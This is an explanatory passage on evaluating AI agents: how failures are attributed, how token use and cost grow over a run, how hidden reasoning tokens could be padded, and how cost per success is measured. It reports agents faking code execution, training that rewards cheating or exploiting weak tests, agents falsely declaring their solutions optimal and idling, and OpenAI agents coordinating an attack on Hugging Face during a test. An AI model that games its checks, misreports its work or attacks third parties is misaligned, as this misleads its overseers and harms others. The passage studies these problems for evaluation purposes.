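A developer looking for weaknesses that recur across many runs may not need to know the exact step where each run failed. Zhang and colleagues tested three prompting methods on long logs, and individual answers were often wrong. In total, though, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures, and so the component most in need of work.

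Failure taxonomies sort failures into types. The best known, MAST, has 14 types derived from 150 logs of multi-agent systems. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, says that MAST covers more than 1,600 logs, and that failures of coordination and system design were found to be as harmful as errors by individual models. The survey also describes a study of 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues group MAST with TRAIL, a 2025 dataset for locating errors in agent logs.

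A type of failure can be common without causing many failed runs. The MAST researchers found that agents often checked their work poorly even in successful runs. If agents skip a check in 60% of failed runs but also in 55% of successful ones, adding the check may do little to reduce failures.

Counts can also reflect how a benchmark was built. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, which tests whether harmful instructions can trick agents into unsafe actions. In 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify, the instructions arrived in a response from an online service. But 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered the instructions that way, so the high share doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

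Judges do better with narrower questions. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote yes-or-no checklists for 20 research tasks, with questions such as whether the agent had used a search tool to find a race calendar. GPT-4.1 gave the same answers as humans 94–99% of the time across 133 questions. A judge can find the answers to these questions in the log, but to name a decisive step it must also judge what would have happened otherwise.

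The checklists caught behaviour that a final answer can hide, such as an agent pretending to run code. They don't show whether an omission mattered. On one task, an agent followed 97% of the prescribed process and still got the answer wrong, while another followed 84% and got it right after doing a sum without the required tool. Someone also has to write the questions for each task, which is difficult when the task can be done in many acceptable ways.

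### Logs too long for anyone to read

The longest Who&When log has 130 steps. Pilditch and colleagues used their software, Transect, to examine a machine-learning study that generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from helper agents. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read it all, assuming three words for every four tokens. Transect places labels, token use and other events on a timeline, with links to the original text, so that a person can decide which parts to read.

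A judge assigned the labels by reading each of the main agent's 580 outputs, along with up to three on either side, and choosing the type of work, such as debugging or writing. This is enough context to recognise debugging, but not to connect a mistake at output 50 with a failure at output 400. The judge can also easily miss work that is spread thinly across many outputs. It labelled only two outputs as forming hypotheses, and Pilditch and colleagues caution that it may have overlooked others because each output could have only one main label.

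Work that passed between agents was harder still to follow. Across 131 sessions, the log recorded 922 occasions when one agent session opened a file that another had written. The purpose remained unclear in 558 of those cases, partly because the harness didn't save everything the agents exchanged, and a stronger judge couldn't recover the missing information.

Pilditch and colleagues had the judge label every output five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs. This agreement shows that the judge is consistent, but its labels could still be wrong. The judge and the agent were also the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the judge may miss the same errors that the agent does. Comparing the judge's labels with those of independent human experts would test whether they are correct.

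### When training and grading share a mistake

Training and evaluation may also use the same mistaken measure of progress, a hypothetical problem that Chen and colleagues call correlated measurement bias. Suppose developers regard testing as progress and reward a coding agent during training whenever it runs the tests. The agent learns to run them after every small edit. If the judge also counts testing as progress, the training reward and the judge's scores both rise, even if the agent fixes no more bugs than before.

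Oh and colleagues score each action by how much training raised or lowered its probability. On the long Who&When logs, blaming the step with the lowest score worked about as well as AgenTracer, a model trained to find failing steps. But the scores depend on what training rewarded. If training had rewarded the agent for cheating, cheating would have become more likely and would get a high score, so the method would tend to overlook it.

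Oh and colleagues' results don't show that this happened. Chen and colleagues avoid calling the problem circular, because researchers can build signals independently and use one to check another. They suggest measuring the bias by comparing several signals built on deliberately different assumptions about progress.

Replay is useful as another check because it doesn't require the evaluator to define progress. But it still relies on a verifier to determine which continuations succeeded. If the agent learned in training to exploit weak tests, and the evaluator uses the same tests, replay will also credit the steps that exploit them.

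## How token use grows over a run and varies between runs

A language model retains nothing between calls, so at every step the harness normally sends it the whole record again: the instructions, the bug report, the model's responses and the result of every tool call. When the coding agent reruns the tests at step 39 of the date repair, the model also processes the search results from step 3 again.

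Suppose the starting prompt contains s tokens and each step adds a tokens to the record. The model reads s tokens at the first step, s + a at the second and s + 2a at the third. Over n steps it reads a total of

ns + a·n(n − 1)/2.

If an agent starts with a 5,000-token prompt, adds 2,000 tokens per step, and rereads the full record at each step, it reads 1.76 million tokens over 40 steps, even though the record is only 83,000 tokens long when the last step begins. Over 80 steps, it reads 6.72 million. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the total because the amount of rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

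This growth is quadratic. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls it exponential, but exponential growth would be much faster, because every extra step would raise the total by the same percentage. In this example, the percentage falls from 4.8% at the 41st step to 2.5% at the 81st.

Text added to the record early in a run uses more tokens than the same text added later, because the model rereads it at every remaining step. If a test prints a 10,000-token log at step 5 of a 40-step run, rereading it adds 350,000 tokens over the next 35 steps. If the test prints the log at step 35, rereading it adds only 50,000. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to forecast token use. When the first part of a run adds g tokens to the record and m steps remain, rereading that text adds m × g tokens. In the 40-step example, the first 20 steps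 add 40,000 tokens to the record, and rereading them over the last 20 steps accounts for 800,000 of the 1.76 million.

Agents also read far more tokens than they write in everyday work. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed 3.1 million calls that coding agents made for engineers at the software company JetBrains. In the median call, the model received about 400 times as many tokens as it produced.

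### What the tokens cost

Providers charge different prices for different kinds of token:

- **Input tokens** are the text the model reads.
- **Output tokens** are the text it writes, including its tool calls.
- **Reasoning tokens** are text the model writes before its visible answer. Providers bill them as output but often don't show them to the user.
- **Cached tokens** are input the provider has already processed. When the harness sends the same text again, the provider charges a reduced rate, called the cached-read price. Some providers also charge extra to store the text the first time, which they call a cache write.

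Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens for input, $20 for output, $5 for a cache write that lasts five minutes, and $0.20 for a cached read. Suppose the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens each step adds. With caching, the provider writes 83,000 input tokens to the cache during the 40-step run, and the model reads the other 1.677 million from it.

| | 40 steps | 80 steps |
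|---|---|---|
| Input without caching | $7.04 | $26.88 |
| Cache writes | $0.42 | $0.82 |
| Cached reads | $0.34 | $1.31 |
| Output | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Total without caching | $7.44 | $27.68 |
| Total with caching (before rounding the parts) | $1.15 | $2.93 |

Caching cuts the bill for the 40-step run by about 85%. Cached reads still grow quadratically, but they are so cheap that doubling the run's length multiplies the total bill by 2.5 instead of 3.7.

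Reasoning can easily cost more than rereading. If the model writes 1,000 reasoning tokens at each step, the 40-step run costs another 80 cents. Ouyang and colleagues point out that reasoning tokens don't add to later input if the harness leaves them out of the record.

The bill also depends on timing. If a slow test lets the five-minute cache expire just before step 40, the provider has to store all 83,000 tokens again. This delay adds about 39 cents, a third of the original bill.

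Some models also cost more per token once the prompt gets long. Anthropic charges five times as much for Claude Haiku 5.5 when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, which would happen at step 49 of the example. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price for long prompts.

### Whether reading or writing costs more

Bai and colleagues broke down the token costs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that cached reads were the largest expense at every stage, from setting up the task to the final checks, even though an output token costs roughly 80 times as much as a cached read.

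That figure doesn't match Anthropic's prices for this family of models. Anthropic charges $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.30 per million tokens read from cache, a ratio of 50. The ratio of 80 matches the GPT-5 prices in the paper's appendix, $10 and $0.125. The appendix also lists GPT-5's price for cached reads as a tenth of the input price, but its cost formula uses a fifth.

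On current price lists, an output token costs 50 times as much as a cached token for GPT-6 Astra, 100 times as much for Claude Opus 5.5 and 200 times as much for Claude Fable 5.2. Cached reads cost more in total than output only when the number of cached tokens read per output token exceeds this price ratio. In the 40-step example, the model reads 84 cached tokens for every output token, so output costs slightly more than cached reads at Opus 5.5's prices, but cached reads would cost more at Sonnet 4's.

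Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that for another model, Kimi K3, output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. The results imply that an output token cost about 50 times as much as a cached input token, the same ratio as for Sonnet 4, but the agent read only about 35 cached tokens for each token it wrote. Most tokens were input in both studies, but whether input accounts for most of the cost depends on the model, the harness and the prices.

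### Shortening the record

A harness can slow the growth by replacing old parts of the record with a summary. Suppose it does this every 20 steps, and the model continues from the original 5,000-token prompt and a 5,000-token summary. In each later block of 20 steps, the model reads 20 × 10,000 + 2,000 × 190 = 580,000 tokens.

In general, if the harness shortens the record to r tokens every m steps, each block of m steps reads

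mr + a·m(m − 1)/2

tokens. The size of a block stays fixed, so the total now grows in proportion to the number of steps. Counting the calls that write the summaries, the 40-step run reads 1.1 million tokens instead of 1.76 million, and the 80-step run reads 2.4 million instead of 6.72 million.

The cost falls much less than the token count, because most of the tokens removed were cheap cached reads. Writing each summary and storing the new version of the record also add to the cost. At Opus 5.5's prices with caching, the 40-step run would cost $1.14 instead of $1.15, and the 80-step run $2.43 instead of $2.93.

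Developers have reported larger savings. Smith (2025), in *OpenHands Context Condensensation for More Efficient AI Agents*, describes a summariser built into OpenHands, a harness for coding agents. Once summarising began, the cost per step settled at less than half the cost with the full record. The agent solved 54% of a set of SWE-bench Verified tasks with summaries and 53% without them. A simpler method may work as well. *The Complexity Trap* reports that leaving out old tool results halved the cost, and that the agent solved about as many tasks as it did with summaries.

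Shortening the record of a run can also increase its cost. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested tools that compress what a coding agent reads. The most aggressive setup removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool results but raised the bill by 6.8%. Compression could lead the agent to look up more information, run more tests or take more steps, which offset the savings.

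### Token use and success

Bai and colleagues ran each of eight models four times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used OpenHands without shortening the record of each run. OpenHands now shortens the record with a summariser by default, according to its *context condenser* documentation, so similar runs today might use fewer tokens.

On average, an agent task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-turn chat about code. The three kinds of task came from different datasets, so these ratios don't measure how many more tokens an agent would use to answer the same question. But an evaluator who budgets for an agent benchmark as if it were a set of single-turn questions would underestimate token use by about three orders of magnitude.

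Using more tokens didn't reliably lead to more successes. When the researchers ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost, accuracy peaked at middling cost. It rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then stopped improving. In the more expensive runs, agents repeated views and edits of the same files much more often.

A run may use many tokens because it is already failing, as when an agent misunderstands a bug and keeps searching. Stopping such runs early therefore wouldn't necessarily make agents more accurate. The models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi-K2. Failed runs like these raise the cost per success.

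Agarwal and colleagues found a similarly weak link between token use and output at JetBrains. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made only about 10% more commits (saved changes to a program's code). Commits are a crude measure of work, and engineers also used agents for research and planning, so this doesn't show that the extra tokens were wasted.

Human estimates of difficulty don't predict token use well either. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long a professional would take to fix each bug. The correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship. The ratings had only three categories, so even a perfect match would have scored below 1, but token use still overlapped heavily between categories. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

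An agent's token use can depend as much on its skills as on the problem. In an experiment described in *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), Wu, Anderson and Guha gave five models problems of the same difficulty in four programming languages. Token use varied substantially between languages, partly because the agents repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile in the less familiar ones.

### How much identical runs differ

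Estimates of the variation between runs of the same task range from 30-fold to 1.34-fold, but they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Up to 30-fold | The most extreme difference between runs of one task (Bai and colleagues) |
| About twofold | The most expensive of four runs divided by the cheapest, averaged over tasks (Bai and colleagues) |
| 1.34-fold | The typical spread of 15 runs around their average (Smékal) |

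Smékal's figure is a geometric standard deviation, which measures spread as a factor instead of an amount. If costs follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for quantities that vary by factors, about two-thirds of runs cost within a factor of 1.34 of the typical cost. For a task that typically costs $1.00, that range is 75 cents to $1.34.

The second and third figures roughly agree. With a spread of 1.34, the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the twofold difference Bai and colleagues found.

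The 30-fold difference doesn't fit this pattern. Bai and colleagues had 4,000 sets of four runs, one set for each combination of model and task. If every set had a spread of 1.34, the largest difference within a set would be only about five- or sixfold. Token use probably varies much more on some tasks, perhaps because one run stops early while another gets stuck repeating itself. The 30-fold figure could also come from comparing runs by different models, since the paper describes it only as a difference between runs on the same task.

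Smékal's tasks were also unlikely to produce such extremes, because there were only five, the agent solved four of them at least 98% of the time, and each run was limited to 120 steps and $4. Agents can use more tokens on longer tasks. *Beyond Code Generation* reports that early runs of SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long software tasks, averaged 27.2 million tokens, with a small share using far more. In the example with 2,000 new tokens per step, a run would reach 27.2 million tokens after 163 steps.

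A few trials may be enough to predict the usual bill for a routine job that an agent repeats every night. With a spread of 1.34, the average of four runs would typically be within about 15% of the true average. However, four runs are unlikely to include a rare run that costs 30 times as much.

### How the wording of a task affects its cost

Smékal tested whether a better description of the task would make an agent cheaper to run. Five tasks from SWE-bench Verified each had 12 descriptions, ranging from unedited test output to the exact code change needed. Kimi K3 attempted every version 15 times at each of three reasoning settings, for a total of 2,700 runs.

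The most complete ordinary description had sections for the user's problem, examples of correct behaviour, requirements and assumptions. Shortening it to a brief account of the user's problem removed several hundred tokens from the prompt, but the agent took 16.4% more steps and the cost rose by 29.7%. In the 40-step example, that increase would mean about 47 steps, and the model would read roughly 35% more tokens even with a prompt 500 tokens shorter.

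The size of the effect is uncertain. Under Smékal's model, the true average increase has a 90% probability of being between 5.1% and 58.7% (the 90% credible interval). The increase was between 13% and 24% on four of the tasks and 115% on the fifth. The shorter description had no measurable effect on how often the agent succeeded.

Longer task descriptions weren't always better. Removing the requirements or the assumptions made no clear difference to cost, while removing the concrete examples of correct behaviour added 7% to the number of steps. At the lowest reasoning setting, unedited test output was the cheapest description on four of the five tasks, excluding the description that gave away the solution. Giving away the solution cut the cost to between 5% and 19% of the full description's, which suggests that most of the cost comes from finding and checking a solution rather than writing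 it out.

The reasoning setting affected cost more than any ordinary change in wording did. The typical cost of a run rose from about 12 cents at the lowest setting to 56 cents at the highest. None of the descriptions made the cost more consistent between runs.

### Predicting the bill

Bai and colleagues asked agents to predict their own token use. Each agent could inspect the code and run existing tests, but had to give an estimate instead of fixing the bug. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, so the predictions accounted for no more than about 15% of the variation. All eight models tended to underestimate their use, especially of input tokens. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the prediction cost more than twice as much as the task itself.

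The prompt included a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have influenced the models' answers. When the researchers removed the example for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models' estimates became even lower and less accurate.

Newer agents are also too confident in their estimates. Ouyang and colleagues asked them for a range that should contain the actual total 90% of the time. On tasks the agents ran repeatedly, their ranges contained the total only 52.7% of the time.

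Running the task once can give a much better estimate. Smékal's method first uses other tasks to learn how cost changes with the description and the reasoning setting. It then runs the new task once at the lowest setting, which costs 11 cents on average, and scales the learned pattern to match the cost of that run. For example, if the highest setting usually costs five times as much as the lowest and the trial run costs 10 cents, the method predicts 50 cents for the highest setting.

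Without a trial run, the median prediction was wrong by 161%. One trial reduced the error to 36%, and ten reduced it to 25%. The first trial helps so much because costs differ more between tasks than between runs of the same task. Median costs ranged from 11 cents to $1.16 across Smékal's five tasks, while runs of the same task under the same conditions typically varied by a factor of only 1.34.

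The trial is itself an attempt at the task, so it may fix the bug when the developer only wanted to estimate the cost of fixing it. The method is more useful to an evaluator who plans to run the same benchmark many times, or to a company whose agent does the same job every night. Smékal tested it on only five tasks, each time learning the pattern from four and predicting the fifth.

A developer with a new bug can instead update the forecast as the agent works. TokenCast, Ouyang and colleagues' method, learns from records of finished runs and predicts how many tokens remain from how the current run's record has grown so far. The researchers compared it with a simple forecast that always gives the median from past tasks. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, TokenCast's average error was 20% smaller before the run started and 38% smaller once it was under way.

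Better forecasts can also help decide when to stop a run. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded runs and compared a limit based on TokenCast's forecasts with a fixed limit on tokens. The forecast-based limit saved an average of 21.3% of the tokens while letting the same share of runs reach their recorded end. The test didn't measure how many of those runs had solved the task.

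## Costs that a reported figure leaves out

An agent's cost can be hidden in three ways. The provider may charge for text that the customer never sees, the evaluator may know the full cost but publish only part of it, or the cost may be unpredictable because runs of the same task differ so much. Evaluators can publish what they left out, but only the provider can reveal the text it conceals. Neither disclosure would make the cost of the next run predictable.

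### Reasoning that the customer pays for but can't see

Providers bill reasoning tokens as output even when the customer sees only the answer. In an example from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), the customer received an answer of just over 300 tokens and paid for another 2,624 tokens of reasoning. Providers hide the reasoning partly because competitors could use it to train their own models.

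The provider tells the customer how many reasoning tokens it is charging for, but the customer has no text to count. Comparing the number with earlier ones helps little, because the length of reasoning varies widely on the same question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, put the same mathematics questions to three models six times each. The longest reasoning was on average 2.6 times as long as the shortest, so a count that was 50% too high would look normal.

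The problem affects a single model as much as an agent, but an agent makes many more calls. In the 40-step run that cost $1.15 plus 80 cents for reasoning, overcounting the reasoning tokens by 10% would add 8 cents.

A false token count would be a misleading measure of how much computation the model needed. The evaluator's dollar figure would still be correct, because customers would pay that amount.

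### Proposals for checking the count

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) proposes that a trusted outside auditor check the token count without reading the reasoning. The method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and hashes, which are short codes that change when the data they are computed from changes.

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It computes an embedding for every token and every block, using a model that the auditor has chosen.
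2. The provider hashes each token's embedding together with its block's, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. It gives this final hash to the auditor, and can't alter the record afterwards without changing it.
3. A customer who doubts the bill picks some of the blocks at random, initially 30% of them, and a tenth of the tokens in each. The provider hands over the embeddings for those tokens and the other hashes needed to recompute the final one. If the result doesn't match, the record is false.
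4. Two small neural networks judge whether the chosen tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the scores are too low, the customer tries another block. If the customer runs out of blocks without a pass, the auditor flags the provider, and the customer can ask to see the reasoning.

The hashes reveal when a provider reports more tokens than its record contains. The neural networks check for invented tokens, which a provider could add to the record before hashing it.

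The audit catches heavy padding more often than light padding. When Sun and colleagues added three invented tokens for every genuine one, the better version of their method detected 94.7% of cases on average, compared with 40.1% when the provider forged only 10% of the tokens. They argue that a provider has less reason to cheat on such a small scale. But reasoning accounted for $1,103 of the $1,169 that Chen, Zhang and colleagues spent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so padding it by 10% would have raised the total by about 9%.

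Repeated audits would make padding easier to catch. If a provider padded every response by 10% and each audit had an independent 40.1% chance of catching it, the provider would escape ten audits in a row only 0.6% of the time. An honest provider would fail some audits too, so the customer would need to know how often that happens. Taken separately, the two networks misjudged 12% and 17% of honest samples.

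Some of these errors may be hard to avoid, because genuine reasoning can have little to do with the final answer. A coding agent may spend a page considering the wrong file before finding the right one. Sun and colleagues tested their method on the open model DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about mathematics, code, medicine and general questions, not on agent runs, where such dead ends may be more common.

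The method also needs the cooperation of the provider, which has to compute the embeddings and, with blocks of 256 tokens, disclose data on 38% of the blocks in an average honest response. Even a perfect audit would establish only that the model wrote the tokens, not whether it needed to write so many.

A provider can also overcharge for text that the customer can see, because a word can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus". A model might generate it as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider reports four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer pays twice as much for the same word and can't prove which split the model used.

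Providers could publish the probability of each token, which would make strange divisions of text into tokens look suspicious. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is computationally hard, but a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest one. The researchers also wrote a simpler search program that finds longer, plausible divisions and earns more than it costs to run.

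They therefore recommend charging by the character. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider divides it into tokens, so misreporting the division would gain the provider nothing. They prove that pricing by the token removes the incentive to misreport only if each token's price is proportional to its number of characters. This solves the problem for visible text, but it doesn't stop a provider from inventing hidden reasoning, whose characters the customer can't count either.

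*Predictive Auditing* instead estimates how long the reasoning should have been. For a single request, normal variation would hide all but a large overcharge. Over thousands of requests, the variation would average out, and even a steady 10% excess might be visible. But if the estimator learned from counts that the provider had already inflated, it would treat them as normal.

Sun et al. and Artola Velasco et al. simulated these forms of overcharging with open models. Their experiments show that providers have the opportunity and an incentive to overcharge, but not that any commercial provider has done so.

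### When the model with the lower price costs more

Even if every token count is accurate, list prices can mislead buyers about which model costs less to run. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran eight models on 11,872 questions from nine benchmarks, none of which involved agents. They defined list price as the price of a million input tokens plus the price of a million output tokens, and compared every pair of models on every benchmark. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run.

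The table shows how this happened on one question from AIME, a mathematics competition. Both models answered correctly.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Answer tokens | 562 | 586 |
| Cost of reasoning and answer | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

Gemini 3 Flash cost $643 over all nine benchmarks, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 3,000 questions from many subjects, Gemini 3 Flash cost $219, compared with $35 for GPT-5.2. Which of two models costs more can also depend on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 cost more than GPT-5.2 on AIME ($9.45 against $6.19) but less on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge ($41 against $69).

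Reasoning tokens account for most of the reversals. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues excluded the cost of these tokens, the average number of reversals among the 28 pairs of models fell from 6.1 to 1.8 per benchmark.

In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro despite its lower list price. But the researchers had left Haiku's extended reasoning off, so they were comparing a model that reasoned at length with one that answered almost immediately. By the costs they report, Haiku is involved in 25 of the 55 reversals. Without Haiku, 30 of 189 comparisons are reversals, or about 16%.

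Chen, Zhang and colleagues added agent tasks when they revised the paper in May 2026, and the new version reports a reversal rate of 32% over 12 tasks. It also includes a newer model, GPT-5.4, so the agent tasks may not account for the whole increase. Nous Research's earlier comparison, *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, so some cost more per question despite their lower per-token prices.

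*The Price of Thinking* (2026) identifies three limits of the work by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. They ran each model at only one reasoning setting, analysed cost separately from quality, and didn't sort paid attempts by outcome. The reasoning setting could easily reverse the ranking of two models, since it changed the typical cost of Smékal's coding runs almost fivefold. If cost is analysed separately from quality, a model can look cheap because it stops before solving the task. Without knowing which paid attempts succeeded, a reader can't calculate the cost per success.

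The list price used in these comparisons also leaves out the price of cached tokens, and the coding agent reads the great majority of its tokens from the cache. The same 40-step run could therefore cost quite different amounts on two models with the same input and output prices.

### What a benchmark table can leave out

An evaluator's software can record every call it makes to a model, so the evaluator can usually find the full cost of a benchmark, but the published table may include much less of it. The invented bill below is for a task in which a coding agent repairs the invoice program and a second language model plays a customer who answers the agent's questions about rounding. The table in the imaginary paper lists the cost of this task as $1.00.

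| Item (all figures invented) | Cost | Would a business using the agent pay it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's calls in the run that passed (the reported figure) | $1.00 | Yes |
| Two earlier attempts that failed, and calls repeated after errors | $1.60 | Yes, if it also needed three attempts |
| Helper agents | $0.45 | Yes |
| Calls that summarise the record | $0.10 | Yes |
| Simulated customer | $0.15 | No, a real customer would answer |
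| Model that judges the work | $0.20 | Only if it checked work the same way |
| Tuning the agent on the benchmark ($300 over 200 tasks) | $1.50 | Not for each repair |
| **Total** | **$5.00** | |

The business would pay $3.15 for the repair. Another evaluator repeating the test with the finished agent would pay $3.50, and the developer spent $5.00. Any of these could be the right figure to publish, depending on who wants to know, but the $1.00 isn't the full cost to any of them.

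Tuning is the hardest cost to assign. Developers adjust an agent's instructions and tools by running it on the benchmark many times, and the tuning cost per task depends on how many tasks they divide the total by. A total of $300 comes to $1.50 per task over 200 benchmark tasks, but would come to 0.3 cents per repair over 100,000 repairs for paying customers. The developer can avoid choosing by reporting the $300 separately.

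Leaving failed attempts out of the reported cost is most misleading when the score allows several attempts per task. If an agent gets three tries at each task and a success on any of them counts, the cost has to include all three, because the success rate is based on all three.

Helper agents can account for most of the tokens, as they did in the machine-learning study that Pilditch and colleagues examined. *Tokenomics* (2026) describes a similarly uneven split in ChatDev, where several agents write software by talking to one another. Code review used the most tokens, far more than an even share. Most of the tokens were input, because the agents kept reading one another's messages. A table that gave only the cost of writing the code would therefore leave out most of the cost. This was a preliminary study of one system, and the researchers want to repeat it with more tasks and models.

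The cost of coordinating agents varies more. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLA, a system for long research tasks in which one agent, the Advisor, assigns experiments to others. The Advisor used 0.24–0.51% of the tokens and accounted for 1.2–2.3% of the cost. In SwarmResearch, a competing system, the coordinating agent used 8.4–10.7% of the tokens and accounted for 6.1–7.4% of the cost. Leaving out the coordinator would noticeably understate the cost of SwarmResearch but would hardly change the figure for SLA.

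The Advisor's tokens cost more than average, while those of SwarmResearch's coordinator cost less, probably because the Advisor starts each session from scratch. SwarmResearch's coordinator keeps one long session and rereads much of it at the cached price.

Evaluators can find many omissions by comparing the total in their table with the provider's invoice for the same period. This works only if the helper agents, simulated customers and judges all use the same account. To see where the money went, evaluators also need the harness to label each call with its purpose, as SLA's does when it records token use by role.

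### Budgets measured in hours

Some experiments report how long the agents ran instead of how many tokens they used. Zhang, Ji and colleagues object that the developers of CORAL, another system for automated research, ran agents for long periods without reporting token counts.

*CORAL* (2026) describes a system whose token use is hard to estimate from its running time. Several agents work at the same time and share notes through a common set of files. The software periodically prompts them to record what they have learned, or to try something new when progress stalls. If each agent processes 5 million tokens an hour while working, then in ten hours one agent processes 50 million tokens and eight agents process 400 million. If the agents spend half of that time waiting for tests to finish, the totals are half as large. A report that gives only the ten-hour running time doesn't let readers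 work out the token total.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues ran CORAL with a token counter on a task that involved speeding up a program for graphics processors. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion, so about 77% of the tokens were used without any further improvement. Readers could not have learned this from a final score and a running time. In 98% of the final 1,500 sessions, the agents made no tool calls. They repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue. This was a single run, chosen by researchers presenting a competing system, so it may not be typical of CORAL.

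The token budget can also decide which system looks best. On four long programming tasks, SLA was behind the strongest competitor on each task after 175 million tokens and ahead on all four after 700 million. Each system ran only once per task, so chance may have affected some of these results. Still, readers given only the running time in hours couldn't have known which token budget a result came from.

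Zhang, Ji and colleagues add input and output tokens together, so their totals don't show what each system cost. On one programming task, SLA matched the final performance of the strongest competitor with 93% fewer tokens, but the percentage saved in dollars could be smaller.

### The evaluator's own bill

One long run can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, according to Zhang, Ji and colleagues. They could afford three runs of each system in one of their main comparisons, but only one run of each in the others.

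Investigating agents' behaviour after something goes wrong can cost far more. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates in a footnote that the investigators used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for calls to models. That is ten times what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost, and it doesn't include the investigators' time.

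Much of the work was reading. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long logs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The credits come to about $300 per log, although some of the money paid for experiments.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted the credits free of charge, as its standard policy allows. An investigator without free credits would have to raise the money or examine fewer runs. Money alone might not have been enough, because OpenAI also gave the investigators unusually high rate limits on its models, which let them analyse the logs quickly.

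## Comparing agents when success, cost and surrounding software all differ

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an agent needs 1/p attempts on average for each success. Its average cost per success, including failed attempts, is therefore c/p.

Suppose a company wants an agent to repair bugs in its invoice software. Agent A costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time, so its cost per success is $2.00. Agent B costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time, so it looks cheaper at $1.60 per success.

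But someone has to check whether each attempt worked. If each check takes $2.00 of a programmer's time, A's cost per success rises to $3.00 / 0.5 = $6.00 and B's to $2.40 / 0.25 = $9.60. A is now cheaper because it needs an average of two checks per success, while B needs four. The agents break even at 20 cents a check, so B is the better choice only if checks cost less than that, as they can with automatic tests.

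The measure also assumes that the company can keep retrying. If it can attempt each bug only once, A costs 60 cents more per bug than B and fixes 25 more out of every hundred, so each additional repair costs $2.40. A company that values a repair at $10 should choose A, even if checking is free and A has the higher cost per success.

### Tasks that an agent never solves

Dividing c by p gives the cost of retrying until success only if a failed task has the same chance of success on the next attempt. For example, one version of agent B might have a 25% chance of fixing any bug on any attempt, while another always fixes the same quarter of the bugs and never fixes the others. After one attempt at each of 100 bugs, both versions have spent $40 and fixed about 25, which is about $1.60 per success.

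Now the company retries each unfixed bug up to three more times. The first version fixes about 68 bugs for $109, which is still $1.60 each. The second costs $130 and still fixes only 25, at $5.20 each.

METR's agents were closer to the second version, since in most sets of repeated runs the agent either passed every time or failed every time. Bai and colleagues found 100 tasks that all eight of their models failed. They suggest that models can't reliably recognise a task they can't solve and stop, so the models keep exploring and rereading while the customer pays.

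Cost per success can even rank a nearly useless agent above a more capable one. If an agent costs one cent per attempt and can fix only the two simplest of 100 bugs, trying each bug once gives a cost per success of 50 cents but leaves 98 bugs unfixed. Evaluators can prevent this misreading by also reporting the share of tasks the agent solved at least once and how many attempts it had.

### The frontier of cost and accuracy

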